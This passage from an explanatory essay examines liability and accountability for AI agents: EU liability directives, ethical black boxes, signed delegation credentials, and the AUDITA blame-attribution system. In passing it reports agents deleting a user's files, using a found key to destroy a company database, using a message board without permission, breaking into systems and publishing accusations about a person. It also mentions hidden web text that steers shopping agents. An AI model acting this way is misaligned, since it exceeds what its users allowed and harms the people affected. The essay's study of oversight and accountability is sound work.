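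The woman must first make her claim plausible. She might have a backup report showing that the photographs existed on Monday, and a message from the agent on Tuesday saying that it had finished tidying the folder. The court must then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets during the case and require the maker to present technical evidence in an understandable form. The maker can also ask her for evidence, such as her instructions to the agent.

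If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the agent was defective. It must also presume this if she shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the loss during normal use. Once she has established a defect, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

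These presumptions don't help if the maker hands over all its evidence and the evidence still explains nothing. In that case, if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the woman, she only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, and the court must then presume it.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that her son deleted the photographs from his phone. But if neither side can explain the loss, the presumption stands and the maker pays. This seems fair because the maker chose to sell a product it could not explain and can spread the cost over all its customers.

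### Where the directive stops

Opacity can still help a maker avoid liability. A maker is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. A developer might argue that no available test could have revealed a flaw hidden in billions of weights. Member states can exclude this defence in some circumstances. It should also become harder to use as incidents accumulate, since it is now well known that agents sometimes delete things they shouldn't.

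The Omnibus has weakened the presumption based on broken safety rules, at least for now, because the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, an obvious source of such rules, don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028. Claimants also can't obtain disclosure of logs that a maker never kept.

The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. It compensates only individuals. It would therefore not have helped Moffatt or CK, who suffered none of these kinds of damage, or PocketOS, which lost a business database. It doesn't cover Shambaugh's damaged reputation either, and it excludes free software developed outside a commercial activity.

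### The liability law that the Commission withdrew

A second proposal from 2022, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered more of these losses. It concerned fault-based claims, in which the victim has to show that somebody was careless or broke a duty. A Council of the EU document describes it as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for such claims. Victims could have used it to claim against operators as well as developers for any damage that national law recognises, including financial loss and discrimination.

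The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken the duty in question. Courts could also have presumed a causal link between a company's fault and what its AI did or failed to do. This second presumption would have applied only if the victim proved the fault (or the court presumed it), showed that the fault had probably influenced the AI's output, and proved that the output had caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the court would also have had to consider the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

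The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Supporters of the withdrawal could also argue that companies already had to comply with the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive, and that national courts have their own ways of easing the burden of proof. The proposal's presumption about what a fault had caused would also have given little help to victims who couldn't show any fault.

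Axel Voss, who was in charge of the proposal in the European Parliament, opposed the withdrawal. The main argument against it is that fault-based claims now depend on 27 national legal systems. The same loss from the same agent might lead to compensation in one country but not another, and a small company selling across the EU has to find out what each country requires.

The airline's customer would have gained little from the proposal. Her assistant was probably not a high-risk system, so she could not have used the disclosure rule to obtain its instructions. The withdrawal is a greater loss for a rejected job applicant. EU equality law already requires an employer to disprove discrimination once an applicant presents facts that suggest it, but a single rejection letter seldom contains such facts. A disclosure order might have given her the test results that showed how the model treated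 other applicants.

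## Proposals to identify agents and record what they do

A court can't order a company to hand over agent logs it didn't keep, or make an operator pay if nobody can find the operator. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to record what agents do and to tie each agent to a person or company. One of the earlier proposals would give robots something similar to the flight recorders that large aircraft have carried since 1958.

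### A flight recorder for robots

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that robots and other autonomous systems should continuously record their sensor readings and internal state. They called the recorder an ethical black box because they thought it irresponsible to deploy a robot without one. Winfield applied the argument to AIs in general in *back to robot coding part 2 the ethical black box* (Robohub, 2021).

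Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted a standard for the recorder in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. The recorder stores time-stamped records of what the robot sensed, how it moved and what it decided, ideally with the reasons. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Every recorder must contain the name and contact details of a responsible person. However, the entry for decisions and their reasons is optional, so a robot could meet the draft standard without recording any reasons.

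*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes the original, more ambitious plan for the recorder, which was to store each step of a robot's ethical reasoning so that an investigator could discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. This might work for a robot whose programmers wrote its ethical rules, because the record could show which rule it applied, but a neural network has no such rules to record.

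*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes how an inquiry might use the recorder. In its imaginary case, an elderly woman called Rose falls off a chair and her care robot doesn't raise the alarm. The investigators interview Rose, the neighbour who found her, a paramedic and the cleaner, and read the recorder's data for the previous 24 hours. The robot had kept losing its connection to the hub that linked it to sensors around the flat, and its own sensors were producing errors. The cleaner says she regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged its sensors. The robot had asked aloud for help with its connection, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem. The investigators conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall, and recommend that it report lost connections to an engineer instead of to Rose.

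The proposed team has three independent experts, a manager from the place where the accident happened and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. The manufacturer would have to supply the data and help interpret them. Winfield and colleagues knew of no agency that investigated such accidents, so a real family might have had to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill.

They also point out that investigators of major air accidents may use what they collect only to improve safety, not to punish anyone or support a lawsuit, so that people will speak openly. But Rose might want compensation, and Winfield and Jirotka want the black box to help establish responsibility as well as improve safety. If one recorder is to serve both purposes, someone has to decide which of its data a court may see.

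*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident that volunteers staged in February 2024 to test the method. In the scenario, a warehouse worker wearing powered arm supports got into a scuffle with a colleague, who fell and hurt his back. The worker later collapsed while lifting boxes alone. Two investigators who had not seen these events found that every value in the recorder had dropped to zero when he collapsed, and concluded that the device had lost power. They could not establish whether he had pushed his colleague. The recorder showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but a fault had stopped it from storing the muscle sensors' data that day. A broken recorder could also have produced the zeros, so the investigators suggested adding a regular signal to show that the device was switched on and working.

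### Identifiers, logs and signed delegation

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that a software agent can log its own activity automatically, which makes its actions in some ways easier to trace than a human assistant's. But an agent may use a dozen companies' systems in an afternoon. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers that show the other party whether it is dealing with an AI agent and which one, along with logs of what the agent received and did. The operator can in principle log everything, while a shop or an airline sees only its own part of the exchange. Agents can also start other agents to do part of a job, and Chan and colleagues knew of no method for detecting this.

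An identifier doesn't show that anyone authorised the agent's act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the user issue a digital credential for the agent to present to services. The credential names the agent and the user, lists what the agent may do, and carries a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A service can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent acting for a particular person, who has permitted the action. The scheme extends standards that already let people give a calendar app access to their appointments.

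A service can also learn from the credential what the agent cannot do. In an example by South and colleagues, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can read text but not watch video, so it produces a diagnosis without using a specialist's video assessment. If the agent had used a credential that listed this limitation, the portal could have asked the doctor to watch the recording.

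Payment companies have begun building similar systems. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol that ties the user's signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction and returns a receipt, and a Visa protocol that lets merchants check an agent's identity. The paper's own scheme reserves part of the user's spending limit before each purchase, so two simultaneous orders can't use the same money. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys other schemes, which keep passwords and keys with an intermediary so the agent never holds them. Such a scheme might have saved the database at PocketOS, where a coding agent found a working key in a file.

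### An agent buys a washing machine

Suppose Nadia's washing machine breaks, and she asks her shopping agent to buy a reliable replacement for at most $600. She signs a credential that allows one purchase from any of three shops by Friday. On Wednesday the agent pays $580 for a machine. Nadia later finds that another of the three shops had a better-reviewed one for $430.

| Question | What a good record would show |
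|---|---|
| Which agent placed the order, and for whom? | The agent's identifier and Nadia's signed credential |
| Did she allow it? | Yes: one machine, an approved shop, less than $600 |
| Did the shop change the order afterwards? | No: the order still matches the signed authorisation |
| Did the agent see the $430 machine? | Yes: the operator's log shows that it opened the page |
| Why did it buy the dearer one? | No answer |
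| Did the purchase serve her interests? | No answer |

The choice has several possible explanations. The shop may have hidden text on its page telling AI agents to recommend its products. The operator may earn a commission, which might be listed in a register of commercial goals. Or the model may have picked up a preference for the brand in training, in which case there would be no written instruction for a log to record.

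The record could work against Nadia. If she complains, the shop and the operator can point to her signature, which proves that she allowed a purchase of up to $600 but not that the agent chose well. The shop has all the evidence it needs to defend itself, but only the operator, the company she may want to complain about, has a complete log.

### AUDITA: evidence about many agents at once

Nadia's purchase involved one agent. When dozens of agents give each other instructions, an investigator also has to work out which of them contributed to a bad outcome. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system for this, designed mainly for robots in factories and warehouses.

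Each message between agents identifies its author and includes its content, the earlier messages it responds to, the effect the author commits to bringing about, and a signature. A recorder collects the messages in batches and calculates a short code from each batch and the previous batch's code. If anyone alters a message, the codes no longer match. The manufacturer, the factory's operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold copies of the codes, so none can secretly rewrite the record.

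After an accident, the operator defines the bad outcome, for example that a robot came too close to a worker. AUDITA then works as follows:

1. It follows the citations back from the outcome to every message that led to it.
2. It discards commands that never took effect.
3. It searches for the smallest sets of messages whose removal would have prevented the outcome.
4. It runs the events again without those messages to confirm the result.
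5. It checks whether each agent broke a duty that somebody had registered in advance.

The formula for an agent's causal score is

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of messages in such a set, and |W| is the number of other messages that must be held fixed for the removal to make a difference. In Du and Chen's scenarios |W| is always zero. Suppose two robots push a shelf at the same moment, and either push alone would have toppled it. Preventing the accident means removing both pushes, so each robot scores 1/2. If a planning agent orders a single push and one robot carries it out, removing either the order or the push prevents the accident, so the planning agent and the robot each score 1.

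These scores are therefore not shares of a whole, and in the second case they add up to 2. Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem about shared responsibility depends on shares that add up to exactly 1, so it doesn't apply here. An agent can also get a score for failing to order a stop when it had a duty to do so.

AUDITA finds an agent culpable only if it both contributed to the outcome and broke a duty. Requiring a breach of duty matters because a malicious agent can make an innocent one contribute to an accident. For example, the malicious agent might give a dangerous command only when a certain colleague sends a routine message. Removing that message would have prevented the accident, so the colleague scores 1 for contribution despite doing nothing wrong. Du and Chen staged 600 incidents using attacks of this kind. AUDITA cleared the innocent agent of culpability every time and identified the attacker.

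Missing evidence makes the result less precise. If someone deletes the record of one robot's push, AUDITA gives the other robot a range from 1/2 to 1 and reports that a message is missing.

AUDITA's guarantees assume that investigators can rerun the system exactly, that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. Commercial models that run on a developer's servers usually can't be rerun exactly, so for them AUDITA can offer only statistical estimates from repeated runs. OpenAI's agents used a message board without permission, which suggests that the second assumption can fail too. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination outside the recorded channel in a simulation, AUDITA missed some of the responsibility but did not shift it to anyone else.

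### How well it worked

Du and Chen first tested AUDITA on teams of language models that solved school maths problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. The researchers planted some of the faults. On average, AUDITA's scores were 0.159 away from the correct ones, compared with 0.223 for the best alternative method and 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. But with the smallest of three models, the best alternative method did better than AUDITA.

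In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver that made a mistake and the aggregator that should have caught it were jointly responsible, so naming a single culprit would have been incomplete. (The paper puts the proportion at 95 to 98 per cent, but in one of its three sets of problems it is 91 per cent.)

The other main test used simulated robot accidents modelled on 42 public accident records. AUDITA's scores were exactly right in every type of accident. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, AUDITA assigned no blame, while the language models always named a culprit, even though their instructions allowed the answer "NONE".

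Du and Chen worked out the correct answers using the same theory of causation and the same kind of duties as AUDITA, so the perfect scores show only that the program applies the theory properly. They don't show that an injured worker or a judge would accept the verdict. When they kept the facts fixed and changed only the duties, the verdict on culpability changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. Whoever registers the duties therefore has great power over who gets the blame, and in a factory that could well be the operator.

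Much of AUDITA's advantage also depends on rerunning events. On 184 ordinary logs whose events could not be rerun, a simplified version identified the responsible agent 40.8 per cent of the time, compared with 41.3 to 51.1 per cent for language models. Nobody has yet tested AUDITA on physical robots.

### What developers disclose now

Most widely used agents have nothing like this. For the latest edition of their index, Staufer and colleagues narrowed 95 candidates to 30 agents that were highly autonomous, publicly available and either popular or made by a major company. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each, such as how users can stop the agent and who has tested it. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, including 135 of the 240 on safety.

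Only four of the 30 agents had a safety report about the agent itself rather than the model behind it. For 25, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests, and the researchers found outside testing for three. Twelve either gave users no way to monitor what the agent was doing or only told them when they had reached a usage limit. Four could act autonomously but came with no documented way to stop them.

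Some developers may keep good logs without saying so publicly. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some of the payment schemes may also have spread since the index's cutoff.

Some companies also have commercial reasons not to identify their agents. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser agent did not identify itself as an agent. Another product, Browser Use, advertises that its agent gets past websites' bot defences and browses "like a human".

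### Should the agent answer, or a person?

Cranefield and Oren want agents to take part in accountability themselves. An agent would report what it had done, answer another agent's questions and accept a judgement, which might be a penalty or a new plan to follow. It could also point out circumstances beyond its control. It would decide in advance which information to keep in case it had to explain its actions.

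In *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, published in Undark, Adam Schiavi, a doctor at Johns Hopkins who works on bioethics, responds to the attack on Scott Shambaugh by proposing an "answerability chain", a traceable path from anything an agent does in public to the person who authorised it. That person is publicly named, sets limits on what the agent may do, to whom and with which data, and can switch it off at any time. They remain answerable even if the agent exceeds those limits. Schiavi argues that an agent can simulate regret but can't bear a punishment or repair the damage, and that treating it as a person would invite "responsibility laundering", in which people blame the agent.

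The two proposals suit different problems. If a delivery agent keeps sending parcels to a closed depot, another agent can question it and correct its plan within seconds, and no human needs to answer for the error. Shambaugh, however, wanted to know who had let an agent publish accusations about him, and the agent's own account of its actions would not have given him anyone to hold responsible.

A named person can become a scapegoat, though. In their paper on robot accidents, Winfield and colleagues cite M. C. Elish's phrase "moral crumple zones" for cases in which human operators take the blame for failures they could not fully control. Schiavi requires the named person to have real authority. A regulator could check this by asking whether that person had ever stopped the agent and, if so, what happened.

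### Privacy, cost and people who don't take part

A log detailed enough to explain Nadia's purchase would also contain her address, her budget and perhaps private messages. If her agent showed the same identifier everywhere, shops could combine their records and track her across the internet. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for separate parts of life, such as work and home. The identifier could also work like a car's number plate, which anyone can read but only certain authorities can match to a name. For private individuals, this seems better than Schiavi's public naming, since they may have good reasons for not telling a clinic's website who they are. A company that lets an agent publish articles has a much weaker claim to anonymity.

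Deleting old data also protects privacy, but how long to keep it depends on how long the harm takes to become visible. A flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's may keep only 30 seconds, which is enough for a crash. Chan and colleagues give the example of a hiring agent whose bias becomes visible only across many decisions over a long time. If the agent's records were deleted as quickly as a flight recorder's, the evidence would be gone by then.

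AUDITA's records take up about 118 kilobytes per incident, so a million incidents would fit on an ordinary laptop. Analysis is harder to scale, because the time it takes roughly doubles with every extra message that might have contributed to the incident. Analyzing eight such messages took about one second, and 14 took about a minute. At that rate, 24 would take around 18 hours, and an incident involving hundreds of agents would be infeasible to analyze without some shortcut.

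The most serious objection is that the worst operators won't join. MJ Rathbun's unknown operator had no reason to register, and agents that break into a company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, may not present a credential. Websites could respond by refusing agents without a signature. Some agents would then pose as humans, and the sites would have to ask human visitors to prove that they are people. That is reasonable before a bank transfer but excessive for reading a news article. Even a partial scheme would help somewhat, because once most honest agents carry signatures, a shop can look more closely at orders from agents that don't.

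A record is also of little use to people who don't know that an agent was involved. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania in which software may classify a patient's X-ray without a clinician checking the result. Patients are not told about the software and have no formal way to ask for a human opinion. The paper also notes that, as of 2024, no African country had put formal AI regulation into effect, so there may be no authority with the power or skill to read the logs.

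### A record of actions is not a record of reasons

The investigators in the exoskeleton experiment warned that data logs can be persuasive and misleading because they record only part of what happened. Signatures could make this worse. A signature on an agent's written reasoning proves that nobody changed the text afterwards, but a judge might easily take it as proof that the text is true. A signed explanation is still incomplete if the model left out what influenced it.

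AUDITA has a version of this problem. When an agent cites a message, Du and Chen treat the citation as an admission that the agent acted because of that message. Rerunning the events can show that a cited message made no difference. But AUDITA finds its evidence by following citations, so if an agent fails to cite a message that influenced it, AUDITA may never consider that message as a possible cause. The hint tests suggest that such omissions could be common.

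To find out why an agent acted, an investigator needs a record detailed enough to repeat the decision. For Nadia's washing machine, the record would need to include the exact version of the AI model, the operator's instructions and every page the agent read. The investigator could then delete the shop's hidden text, rerun the purchase several times and see whether the agent still buys the $580 machine.
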